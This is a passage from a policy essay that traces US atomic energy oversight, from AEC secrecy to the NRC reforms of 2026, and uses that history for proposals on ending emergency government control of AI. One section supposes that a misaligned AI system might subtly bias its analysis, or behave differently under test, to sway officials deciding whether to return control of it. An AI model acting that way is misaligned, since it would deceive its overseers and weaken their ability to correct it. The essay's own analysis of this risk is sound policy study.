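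The Commission still hid part of its own research on fallout. To learn how much radioactive material people were absorbing, its researchers collected human tissue, including the bones of stillborn infants, and gave a cover story for why they wanted it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found written evidence that officials had worried about public relations, but had more trouble finding evidence from the time of a national security reason for the secrecy.

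### A boom and a quarrel over cancer

The fallout debate made people more suspicious of nuclear power stations just as utilities began to order them in large numbers. Utilities bought four in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new plants would produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts of electricity, while the reactors already running produced 200 or less. Between 1965 and 1970 the Commission's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its caseload grew by about 600 percent. Getting a construction permit took about a year on average in 1965 and more than 18 months in 1970, and utilities complained bitterly about the delays.

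The larger plants also undermined one of the Commission's main assurances, that the containment building would hold as a final barrier even if the fuel melted. In 1966 the outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pressed the Commission to reexamine this, and a special task force reported in October 1967 that molten fuel from a large reactor might break through. Public safety now depended on emergency cooling systems that would flood the reactor with water before the fuel could melt. Engineers had done little to test these systems, and the Commission was moving money from that research to breeder reactors.

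John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at the Commission's Livermore laboratory, started a more public quarrel. They first upset officials over fallout. Another scientist had blamed fallout for 400,000 infant deaths, but Gofman and Tamplin estimated about 4,000. According to The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, a sympathetic account, the Commission asked them to publish their criticism of the higher figure without giving their own, and they refused.

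In the fall of 1969 they turned to power stations. They calculated that if every American received the permitted average of 0.17 rem a year, there would be 17,000 more cases of cancer a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. The Commission replied that the whole population could never receive that dose, since its limits applied to a person standing at a plant's fence all year. The NRC history reports that most radiation experts agreed with the Commission, and that in 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity allowed in their liquid waste and less than 1 percent of that allowed in gases.

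Gofman and Tamplin were describing the releases that the rules permitted, while the Commission was describing the plants' actual releases, which were far lower. If plants could run so far below the limits, stricter limits would cost them little. Gofman and Tamplin had first asked for limits ten times lower. In June 1971 the Commission proposed design goals that would in effect cut permitted releases about a hundredfold, but its critics were still not satisfied.

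### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The next defeat came in court, over the National Environmental Policy Act, which President Richard Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. The act required federal agencies to consider how their decisions would affect the environment. Henry Jackson sat on the Joint Committee, but he had sponsored the act as chairman of the Senate Interior Committee. The Commission interpreted its new duties narrowly. Under rules it proposed in December 1970, it would rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, and its licensing boards would consider environmental issues only if someone raised them.

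Opponents of two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*. Judge J. Skelly Wright rejected the Commission's "crabbed interpretation" and ordered it to weigh environmental harm itself at each stage of licensing, whether or not anyone objected. Ten years earlier, in the Fermi case, the Supreme Court had let the Commission decide how to apply the Atomic Energy Act. Opponents now had a law that the Joint Committee had not written and that judges were willing to enforce.

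James Schlesinger, an economist who became the Commission's chairman that August, chose not to appeal. In October he told industry leaders not to expect the Commission to fight their political battles. Licensing nearly stopped for more than a year while the staff rewrote its procedures.

### The cooling hearings

In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. They let the coolant escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the water's path, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The result showed that the engineers' methods of predicting an accident could be badly wrong, but not that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

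The Commission tried to keep the tests quiet while it was asking Nixon to support a breeder reactor. According to the NRC history, it withheld information about the tests even from the Joint Committee, which it had a legal duty to keep informed. The committee's members had made clear that they wanted reactors licensed faster, which gave the Commission a reason not to bring them bad news.

In June 1971 the Commission issued interim standards for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the standards vague and meaningless, and some experts at the Commission's laboratories privately shared the group's doubts. The Commission agreed to hold public hearings, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript. Lawyers for the critics questioned the Commission's own specialists under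 oath, and several specialists admitted they were not confident in the standards.

The final rule, in December 1973, tightened the standards modestly, lowering the temperature limit for the fuel's metal casing in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Larger tests at the end of the decade suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the first experiments had. The Commission's engineers may therefore have been mostly right about the reactors, but the Commission lost trust because it had hidden the doubts of people who worked for it.

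### The end of the Commission and the Joint Committee

Critics had wanted to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation since the 1950s, but the oil crisis brought the change about. In June 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency to develop every kind of energy and a separate body to regulate nuclear power. Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States that October. Holifield was one of nuclear power's strongest supporters, but as chair of the House committee on government organization he steered through the House the bill that broke up the agency that had promoted it. He and other supporters could hope that an independent regulator would be easier to trust.

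President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the Commission closed on January 19, 1975. The NRC took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took the laboratories, reactor development and the weapons plants, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Civilians still made the country's nuclear weapons, but no single agency both built reactors and judged their safety.

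Sources date the end of the Joint Committee differently because Congress dismantled it in stages. House Practice's *Joint Committees* (2017) gives January 4, 1977, when the House adopted its rules for the new Congress (H. Res. 5) and took away the committee's power over legislation. The Senate followed in February. The committee still existed in law until U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-110* (1977) abolished it and reassigned its remaining duties. Some accounts date that law to August 5, but its text is dated September 20, 1977. Oversight of weapons went to the armed services committees, and the two chambers divided civilian nuclear power among committees on energy, science, the environment and commerce.

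### Counting hearings and headlines

By then the Joint Committee had lost much of its control over the subject. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones measured this change. *Studying Policy Dynamics*, by Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, explains that the earlier project traced nine issues, including civilian nuclear power, through congressional hearings and the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of magazine articles. For nuclear power, Baumgartner and Jones recorded which committees held hearings and whether the hearings were critical, and they sorted article titles by whether an industry leader would have been pleased to see them.

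In the 1950s article titles were mostly favorable, and the Joint Committee dominated the hearings. Around the end of the 1960s the coverage turned mostly hostile. Hearings became more frequent and critical, and other committees held more of them. Baumgartner and Jones argued that the two changes reinforced each other. Bad publicity gave other committees a reason to claim part of the subject, and their hearings gave reporters more bad news. Insiders could therefore control a policy for twenty years and then lose that control within a few.

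Their counts fit the order of events well, since hostile coverage and rival hearings both came years before the House stripped the Joint Committee of its powers. They are weaker evidence of what caused the change, because reactors were also getting larger and more expensive, the environmental movement was growing, and the Commission gave its critics material by hiding the cooling tests. The counts also can't show whether the new overseers were better informed. Members of a committee that oversaw only a small part of atomic energy had less reason to protect the program, but also less reason to spend years learning about reactors, as Joint Committee members had.

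### Did the separation last?

After 1975 the federal government still promoted nuclear power, but the regulator, the NRC, no longer had to. Supporters of the industry came to think that the NRC had become too cautious. It could get into serious trouble for approving a reactor that later failed, but seldom for delaying a good one. The American company NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received certification in January 2023. A long delay makes a plant more expensive and can leave a utility burning coal or gas in the meantime, which harms people's health in ways that reactor safety reports don't include.

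President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 23, 2025, made this case by comparing reactor approvals before and after 1978. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorized 133 reactors that companies went on to complete, while only two of those it authorized later had entered commercial operation. The comparison overstates the regulator's role. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s mainly because demand for electricity slowed and construction costs rose sharply, and they canceled many that already had permits. Slow licensing added to those costs, but the number of completed plants doesn't measure how much.

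Congress had already passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties. The act, which became law on July 9, 2024, directed the NRC to license reactors more efficiently, lower its fees for advanced designs and rewrite its mission statement. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Regulatory Implementation Summary* (2025) counts 36 milestones that the agency is tracking. The new mission statement, on the NRC's *About ADVANCE Act* page, refers to the "deployment" of nuclear technology and to "efficient and reliable licensing", though the agency adds that safety will always come first. *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society*, from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, notes that regulation must now avoid unnecessarily limiting the technology's benefits. The NRC contended that it still had no authority to consider those benefits in its decisions.

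Trump's order went further, setting deadlines for licensing decisions, generally 18 months for a new reactor, and telling the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the order directs the agency "to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development". That is close to the promotional half of the dual mandate Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954.

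By early December 2026 the agency had finished only part of the work:

| Change to the NRC's rules | Where it stood |
|---|---|
| Use of test data from other departments' demonstration reactors | Final on October 22 |
| Faster hearings when someone contests a license | Final on October 30 |
| Fewer reviews by the outside safety panel | Issued in November, with comments open until December 17 |
| A 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing | Proposed by early July |
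| A broad revision of licensing and oversight rules | Proposed on September 11 |

The two large proposals appear to have missed the November deadline. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought the July proposal might be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. Newsroom America reports that the agency wants to settle most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months.

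The October 22 rule partly reconnects the regulator with the promoters. Companies can now support an application with results from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. In the 1950s, the Commission's licensing staff relied on the Commission's own reactor developers for information. The new arrangement has more safeguards. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the one they want to build.

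The November rule narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Anderson had made permanent in 1957 in response to its warning about the Fermi reactor. The committee would concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" designs and other important safety questions. Gayed (2026) says in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investor newsletter, that 85 license renewals would no longer need the committee's review. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

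Reviewing every routine renewal is probably a poor use of a small group of experts, and they would still review a design as new as the Fermi reactor. The new rule less clearly covers the danger they raised in 1966, which came from making a familiar kind of reactor much larger and might not have looked novel to anyone at first. The rule also covers "emerging safety issues", so much will depend on who decides that an issue is emerging.

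The NRC has also become less independent of the President. Trump dismissed one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The Supreme Court later affirmed the President's power to make such dismissals in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the Court had protected from dismissal in 1935. A President who wants reactors built quickly can now remove a commissioner who votes against one. According to Nuclear News' *The transformation of the NRC*, the agency's membership, mandate and relationship with the executive branch changed more in 2025 than in any comparable period in four decades.

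Some people who favor reform are wary of going much further. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues review five decades of attempts to improve the NRC and find that the current changes are making it more efficient. They warn that the agency could lose the public's confidence unless further changes are carefully targeted.

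## How far does the comparison with AI hold?

In a war or other emergency, a government might take control of the most advanced AI systems without waiting for a law, an open budget or a public debate. This would be crisis-era control, meaning power taken outside the ordinary checks. The Army had such control over atomic energy in 1945. Someone would later have to decide when the AI emergency was over and who should control the systems next. The history of atomic energy can inform that decision only as far as AI resembles atomic energy in the ways that shaped events after 1945.

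### What the U.S. government controls now

The government has not taken over the American AI companies, although officials often borrow the language of the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It puts the program under the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories. The department must connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data on one platform, where researchers can train models and automate experiments. Companies take part by agreement, and the order does not let the government seize their models or computers.

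Congress can also see what it is paying for. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to models. Both chambers rejected a White House request to set aside $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee recommended at most about $468 million for Genesis. The program's director, Darío Gil, told Wilkinson that it could not succeed on the intended scale "without Congress making it their own". He also denied reports that his office was diverting research money to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. But the order requires its annual report to go only to the President, so Congress has to learn what it can through the budget.

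The military's relationship with AI companies is closer to crisis-era control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let the military use them but not for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days on February 24, 2026 to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. On March 3, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

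The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, between the refusal and the declaration. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school. He said a human makes the final decision. Press reports citing U.S. officials blame the school strike on old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

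The military was therefore using a model in a war when it was about to blacklist the model's maker, and the maker could not see how the military used it. Du Pont had no comparable dispute with the Army over Hanford, because the government owned the plant and Du Pont set no conditions on how the Army used the plutonium.

Courts have split over the blacklisting. In August a federal judge in San Francisco called one designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic asked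 for a rehearing on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Voluntary reviews under secret rules

The government has also gained influence over when companies release their models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* cites a clause stating that nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security, a website on national security law, argues that Trump could not have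 created a mandatory permit system anyway without a law to support it.

Within weeks the reviews looked less voluntary. The government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the ban as chaotic. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to users the government had vetted. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI limited access under pressure from the administration. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, treats the two cases as proof that the order had in effect created a licensing system.

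Critics on the left agree. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says that officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

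In September the administration went back to praising cooperation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports an order on "super intelligence," an accord with the industry, and the Vice President's statement that he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By November both Anthropic and OpenAI were selling newer models to the public, so the government had influenced particular releases without gaining lasting possession of anything.

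The four powers at stake in 1945 give a rough measure of how far this is from the Army's position:

| Power | Atomic energy, August 1945 | Advanced AI in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to make | The War Department | Companies, though officials press them to delay or limit some releases |
| Holding the product | The Army | Companies, and anyone with a copy of an openly released model |
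| Knowing the facts | A few people, mostly in the executive branch | Mostly the companies; officials review some models under unpublished rules |
| Granting the money | Congress, mostly without knowing the purpose | Mostly investors and customers; Congress funds Genesis and military contracts |

Control of AI during a crisis is therefore still mostly hypothetical. But the government has already acted hurriedly on individual models, without a law written for the purpose and under rules the public cannot read. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of such interventions, made case by case. Officials could extend this practice quickly in an emergency.

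Several people want the government to go much further. In 2024 a congressional advisory body on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would have some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the government to work with the companies much as the Pentagon works with its contractors, rather than formally nationalize them. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership to take a dangerous technology away from "oligarchs". The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for such control, always on grounds like safety, security and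 jobs. This is a fair warning, but it does not show that the calls for government control of atomic bombs were wrong.

### What the two cases share

Secrecy would probably shape a state AI project as much as it shaped the Manhattan Project. In 1946 Congress cut off Britain without having seen the agreement under which Britain had joined the project. Members who wanted to turn the 2026 framework into law might likewise have to request a copy first. Secrecy worked badly against the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, leaving rivals close behind. Hatz (2025) discusses his argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. If Ord is right, a government could hide an AI program from its own legislature while concealing little from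 its rivals.

Few people understand either technology well enough to judge it from outside. In 1945 many of the people who understood atomic energy were physicists about to leave the Army's program, and they could lobby against their former employer. Many leading AI researchers work for the companies that a government would take over or hire as contractors. They might resist military control as the physicists did, but they would be less obviously neutral about the alternative, since their employers could profit from getting the systems back.

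The two cases also share a belief in a decisive lead. After Hiroshima, some American policymakers thought their country could keep its monopoly on the bomb indefinitely, as Vermeer (2024) recounts in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, but the Soviet Union ended it four years later. The Genesis order describes AI as a "race for global technology dominance", and the proposals for a state project assume that winning it would be worth a great deal.

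This rivalry may be the most important similarity for anyone planning a return of control. Congress passed the 1946 Act in the short interval between World War II and the worst of the Cold War. After that, the Soviet bomb and the Korean War gave presidents reasons to hand the weapons back to the military. In an AI race, each strong new model from China could be a reason to delay or reverse the return of control.

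### Where the comparison breaks down

In 1946 the Army had no private owner to return the bomb to, so the Atomic Energy Act only had to move government property from one agency to another. If a government took over AI systems, it would take them from companies with shareholders, customers and lawyers. "Returning control" might then mean giving the systems back to those companies, handing them to a civilian agency, or keeping them under better supervision by Congress. People who agreed that the emergency was over could still disagree about which of these to choose.

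Private ownership would also create pressure to end the emergency. Anthropic sued while the courts were still open to it and won one of its two cases. In 1945, no one with comparable resources had an interest in taking the Manhattan Project from the government. But AI companies might prefer a profitable contract to opposing the government. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the contributors to Genesis, so a company can oppose the government in court while working with it elsewhere.

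A model is also much easier to copy than a bomb. When the Army handed over its stockpile, officials could count the bombs. A trained model is a set of numbers stored in computer files. An agency could hand over the files and keep a copy, and the new custodian would have no simple way to find out. Vermeer notes that governing nonphysical assets has always been far harder than governing physical ones. Secrecy rules and patents help, but successful systems have mostly relied on monitoring things that inspectors can find.

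Some researchers therefore want governments to track the advanced chips needed to train and run large models, much as they track uranium and plutonium. This would be easier because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones would be harder to detect than hidden nuclear material. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, also point out that controlling chips is much less useful once a model's weights have been released or stolen. AI has nothing quite like fissile material, without which nobody can build a bomb, however much they know.

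Ordinary people already use AI for work, study and advice, while nobody outside the program was using plutonium in 1945. A government that withdrew a popular model would face complaints from its users the same day, which makes a completely secret takeover difficult. The government could still develop a separate military version in secret. The 1946 Act made a whole field of knowledge secret from the moment it was created, and a similar rule for AI would cover the daily work of many companies and universities.

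The speed of AI development could make government control either easier or harder to end. The Hanford reactors stayed useful for years, while a leading AI model can lose its lead in months. A government that stopped investing would soon control only outdated systems, so its power might fade without any formal handover. But officials could always justify keeping control by saying that the next model was the dangerous one. After 1945 Congress could point to a surrender as the end of the emergency, but an AI race may have no clear end date.

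### What students of the analogy conclude

Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite these differences. The works she reviews use nuclear history to understand early attempts at control, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. She finds that the comparison can supply concepts such as deterrence, show what is likely to fail, and make bold proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. She also counts it as a lesson when a nuclear policy would clearly fail for AI.

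This defense is reasonable, but by its standard nearly any history would be useful. Her method also favors the analogy, because she included only works that drew on the nuclear field and made recommendations for AI. That would have excluded critics who simply rejected the comparison. She does report the main objections, along with a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe that nuclear history offers only one case. None of her four categories covers how a government gives up emergency power at home, so this part of atomic history has had less attention than the failed plans for international control.

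Vermeer compares AI with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as well as nuclear technology. He thinks nuclear governance could suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, he considers genetic engineering a better guide. The same AI model, however, can fit both descriptions at different times. Training it requires an expensive data center, but after someone copies the weights, many more people can run it. A government that took control of the model early might later hold only one of many copies and be unable to contain the rest.

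In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) is more critical and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts one part of the comparison, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American President can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others might use to cause great harm. But she distinguishes the direct effect of a weapon from the harm that users of a released model might do later.

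Her point about individuals also applies to a government takeover. Moving the release decision from a chief executive to a President would change who held the power but would not spread it among more people. The move to civilian control in 1947 did not spread the power to order atomic attacks either.

### Could AI influence the decision to return control?

Unlike the bomb, AI could play a part in the arguments over who should control it. Truman relied on what people had told him when he decided in 1948 to keep the bomb in civilian custody, whereas an official deciding whether to give up emergency control of AI systems might rely on reports that those systems had helped to write.

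This matters most if the systems are misaligned, meaning that training has given them aims their developers did not intend. A government that had seized powerful AI would presumably rely on it heavily to assess foreign rivals, test newer models and summarize more material than its staff could read. Officials deciding whether to return control would have questions about the same subjects, such as whether the rival was still a threat and whether another agency could run the systems safely. If the systems' output consistently favored one answer, it could sway the decision without anyone realizing.

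In 1949 the case for the hydrogen bomb depended partly on how soon the Soviet Union might build one, and American intelligence had just been badly wrong about the date of the first Soviet bomb. With so much uncertainty, an analyst could have changed the argument without an outright lie, by searching a little harder for evidence on one side. A misaligned AI system might do the same. It would not necessarily favor keeping the emergency powers, since a hasty transfer to an agency with too few experts might leave the system less closely supervised.

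Human advisers had their own interests. Groves wanted a strong administrator, and the scientists wanted freedom to publish. But Bradbury and Nichols could disagree about custody in front of the commissioners, who then compared their reasons. If several agencies consulted copies of the same AI model, their reports might agree only because the copies shared a bias, and an official could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

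In the 2026 dispute over Claude, both sides already had doubts about how models would behave in military use. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Reuters. Hegseth argued that the company's safety restrictions could compromise operations.

Neither side described a model with hidden aims or one that was manipulating a government. There is no public case of a model distorting advice to keep a government in control of it or to escape that control. On this evidence, the argument is speculative. The atomic case shows that people can hold on to power, or let it gradually return to the military, without AI.

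A more likely danger in the near future is that officials who want to keep their powers will choose a model that produces the analysis they prefer, or instruct one to produce it, and then present the result as neutral. A misaligned model would add to that danger because it could mislead even sincere officials.

Officials can check an AI system in ways that nobody could have used on Groves. They can ask it the same question thousands of times, change one detail, and compare its answers with those of a competitor's model. But a system that behaves well in a test may behave differently when the decision is real. In the reactor cooling hearings of the early 1970s, the Commission's specialists admitted their doubts once lawyers questioned them under oath. An oath cannot bind an AI system, so officials would need evidence obtained without the system to support its answers.

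## What would let emergency control of AI be handed back?

Congress could settle many of the terms of a handover before any emergency begins. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, points out that American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from Congress rather than from the Constitution. Congress can therefore also decide how the powers it grants will end. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog POGO, counts more than 130 powers that a President can use after declaring a national emergency, including some over industrial production and communications facilities. A President might try to apply those to AI companies and their data centers.

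The history of atomic energy suggests six terms for a law on emergency control of AI: a fixed end date, a set date for transferring assets and records, a safety regulator separate from the agency that promotes AI, several congressional committees with access to the facts, secrecy that lapses unless someone renews it, and technical staff from outside the program. Each has drawbacks, and Congress has already tried some of them in other emergencies with poor results.

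### How many votes does it take to end an emergency?

In the early 1970s a Senate committee began studying the effects of ending the national emergency that Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. The committee discovered that three other emergencies were also still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act, which let it end any future emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the President. This was a legislative veto, the kind of power the Joint Committee had used to get the Atomic Energy Commission to do what it wanted.

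The Supreme Court ended that arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. The immigration service suspended his deportation, but the House overruled it with a resolution passed without debate or a recorded vote. The Court held that Congress could change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President. In 1985 Congress rewrote the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

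With every member voting, 218 representatives and 51 senators could have ended an emergency under the 1976 rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. A President can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

| Emergency | House vote to end it | Senate vote to end it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
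| Southern border, early 2019 | 245 to 182 | 59 to 41 | Trump vetoed it; the House voted 248 to 181 to override, 38 votes short |
| Southern border, September 2019 | 236 to 174 | 54 to 41 | Trump vetoed it; the Senate voted 53 to 36 to override, seven votes short |
| COVID-19, 2023 | 229 to 197 | 68 to 23 | President Joe Biden signed it |

Either of the 2019 resolutions would have ended the border emergency under the original rules. By early 2025 members of Congress had introduced 16 such resolutions, and the only one to become law was the COVID-19 resolution, which the President accepted. In February 2026 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, 68 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026) predicted a veto if the Senate agreed.

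A congressional resolution that isn't sent to the President to sign or veto now has only political force. On June 23, 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a House resolution directing Trump to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reports that the measure did not have the force of law and that a White House official said it had "no significance". Trump berated Republican senators the next day, and that night they rejected a war powers resolution. PBS News' *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them* (2026) describes the rejection as an attempt to appease him.

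Legal writers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Weitzman (2021), in a student note for a Columbia law journal, argues that the 1985 amendment undermined the act's basic purpose and that the original procedure was constitutional. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the amendment, thought it made little practical difference, because a President who disagreed with a majority of Congress would deadlock with it under either rule. But under the 1976 rule, the President's emergency powers would have legally ended, and he could have kept using them only by openly defying Congress.

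Mathias had a better case if he doubted that Congress would use the power at all. According to a column in The Hill, Congress had never ended an emergency this way before 2019, even when simple majorities were enough. Congressional leaders can also avoid a vote. In 2021 the House switched off the act's fast procedure for the COVID-19 emergency. The Senate voted twice in 2022 to end that emergency, but the House took no action either time.

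### Do end dates work?

A declaration under the National Emergencies Act also lapses after a year unless the President renews it. Yet The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* found 48 emergencies still running. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to late June 2026. In November 2025, Trump renewed the oldest, which President Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979 when he blocked Iranian government property.

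Emergency powers may continue even after the emergency that supported them expires. In 2012 President Barack Obama declared a new emergency to protect Russian property connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons. An older emergency protecting the same property expired in June 2013, but the protection continued under the new one. An emergency over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but it has continued since.

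Congress also required itself to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli said in 1975 that the bill would force members "to come to grips periodically" with the problem. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee did so twice for the Iranian emergency. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such discussion after 1980 until one in 2005.

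End dates therefore do invite routine renewal when the person holding the power can renew it alone. Congress could instead require its own approval for renewal. The proposed ARTICLE ONE Act, which Weitzman supports, would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it. A President who wanted to keep control would then need a majority in both chambers, instead of the just over a third of one chamber needed to sustain a veto. *Chadha* would not prevent this, because the emergency would end without any action by Congress.

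This rule would be risky if the emergency were real. Suppose the government had taken over a model that could help people make biological weapons, and the two chambers deadlocked over an unrelated issue. Control would lapse on schedule whether or not anyone had made the model safe. Congress could reduce the danger by letting the power to seize more systems end on the fixed date, while giving the government a short extra period to secure those it already held. But officials would have a reason to use the extra period for other things.

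Congress might also renew the powers every year without much thought. The Joint Committee used its annual authorization bills to add projects more often than to question whether the atomic program was too large. A renewal vote makes members take a public position, but they may know only what the program's supporters have told them.

### What would the government have to hand over?

Ending an emergency does not automatically return what the government took during it. Under the National Emergencies Act, termination does not affect "any action taken" or any legal proceeding still unfinished when the emergency ends. A law on AI would need separate provisions for the systems, the people who had been running them and the data.

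The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 listed what the Army had to transfer, but it set no deadline. An AI law could set a deadline and require the agency in charge to keep a register from its first day. The register would record every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), everyone who had access, and every agreement with a company or a foreign government. If such a register had existed in 1945, Congress would have been less likely to write the Act without knowing about Roosevelt's promises to Britain.

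The register of model copies would still depend on honest reporting, because models are easy to copy. Inspectors could compare the register with computer logs and interview the staff, but they could not prove that no other copy existed. The register would also be a valuable target for spies. Destroying surplus copies would reduce that risk, although investigators might later need a copy to find out what the government had done with the model.

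A deadline can also arrive before the new agency is ready. The Atomic Energy Commission had to rely on Army soldiers at first, and a civilian AI agency might similarly depend on military staff or the companies' engineers. Congress could pay for the new agency to hire and train people months before the transfer, but that would mean paying two staffs for a while.

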